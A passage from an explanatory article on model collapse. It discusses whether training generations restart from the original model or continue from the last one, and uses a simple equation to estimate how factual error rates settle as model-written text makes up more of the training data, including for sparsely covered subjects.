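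The experiments also differ in whether each generation restarts from the original model or continues from the last one. *SIGMA* (2026) describes continuing as closer to real practice. That is true of a product that its developer keeps updating, and Roe and colleagues' results suggest that developers should watch such products for traits that grow stronger. A new model pretrained from scratch inherits only text, not parameters, from earlier models. It also has no earlier pretrained model to restore lost facts, so experiments that restart from such a model could underestimate the loss of facts.

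The synthetic share in the simple equation should also exclude text that a model wrote from a reliable source, because such text brings in outside information in each generation, much as human text does. In the mix that Sirovatka and colleagues describe, for example, rephrased web documents made up most of the synthetic text. If 30% of a training set were model-written from memory and each generation added 2% new errors, the error rate would settle at 2.9% even without a filter.

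That average could hide large differences between subjects. People have written a great deal about presidents, so new model-written text will not much change the proportion written by models. But models may soon have written most of the available text about a minor footballer or a small town. If the synthetic share for such a subject reached 90%, the same equation would give an error rate of 20%, and the rate would be higher for a subject where models make more new errors. None of these experiments measured error rates by subject in a large pretraining set over several generations.
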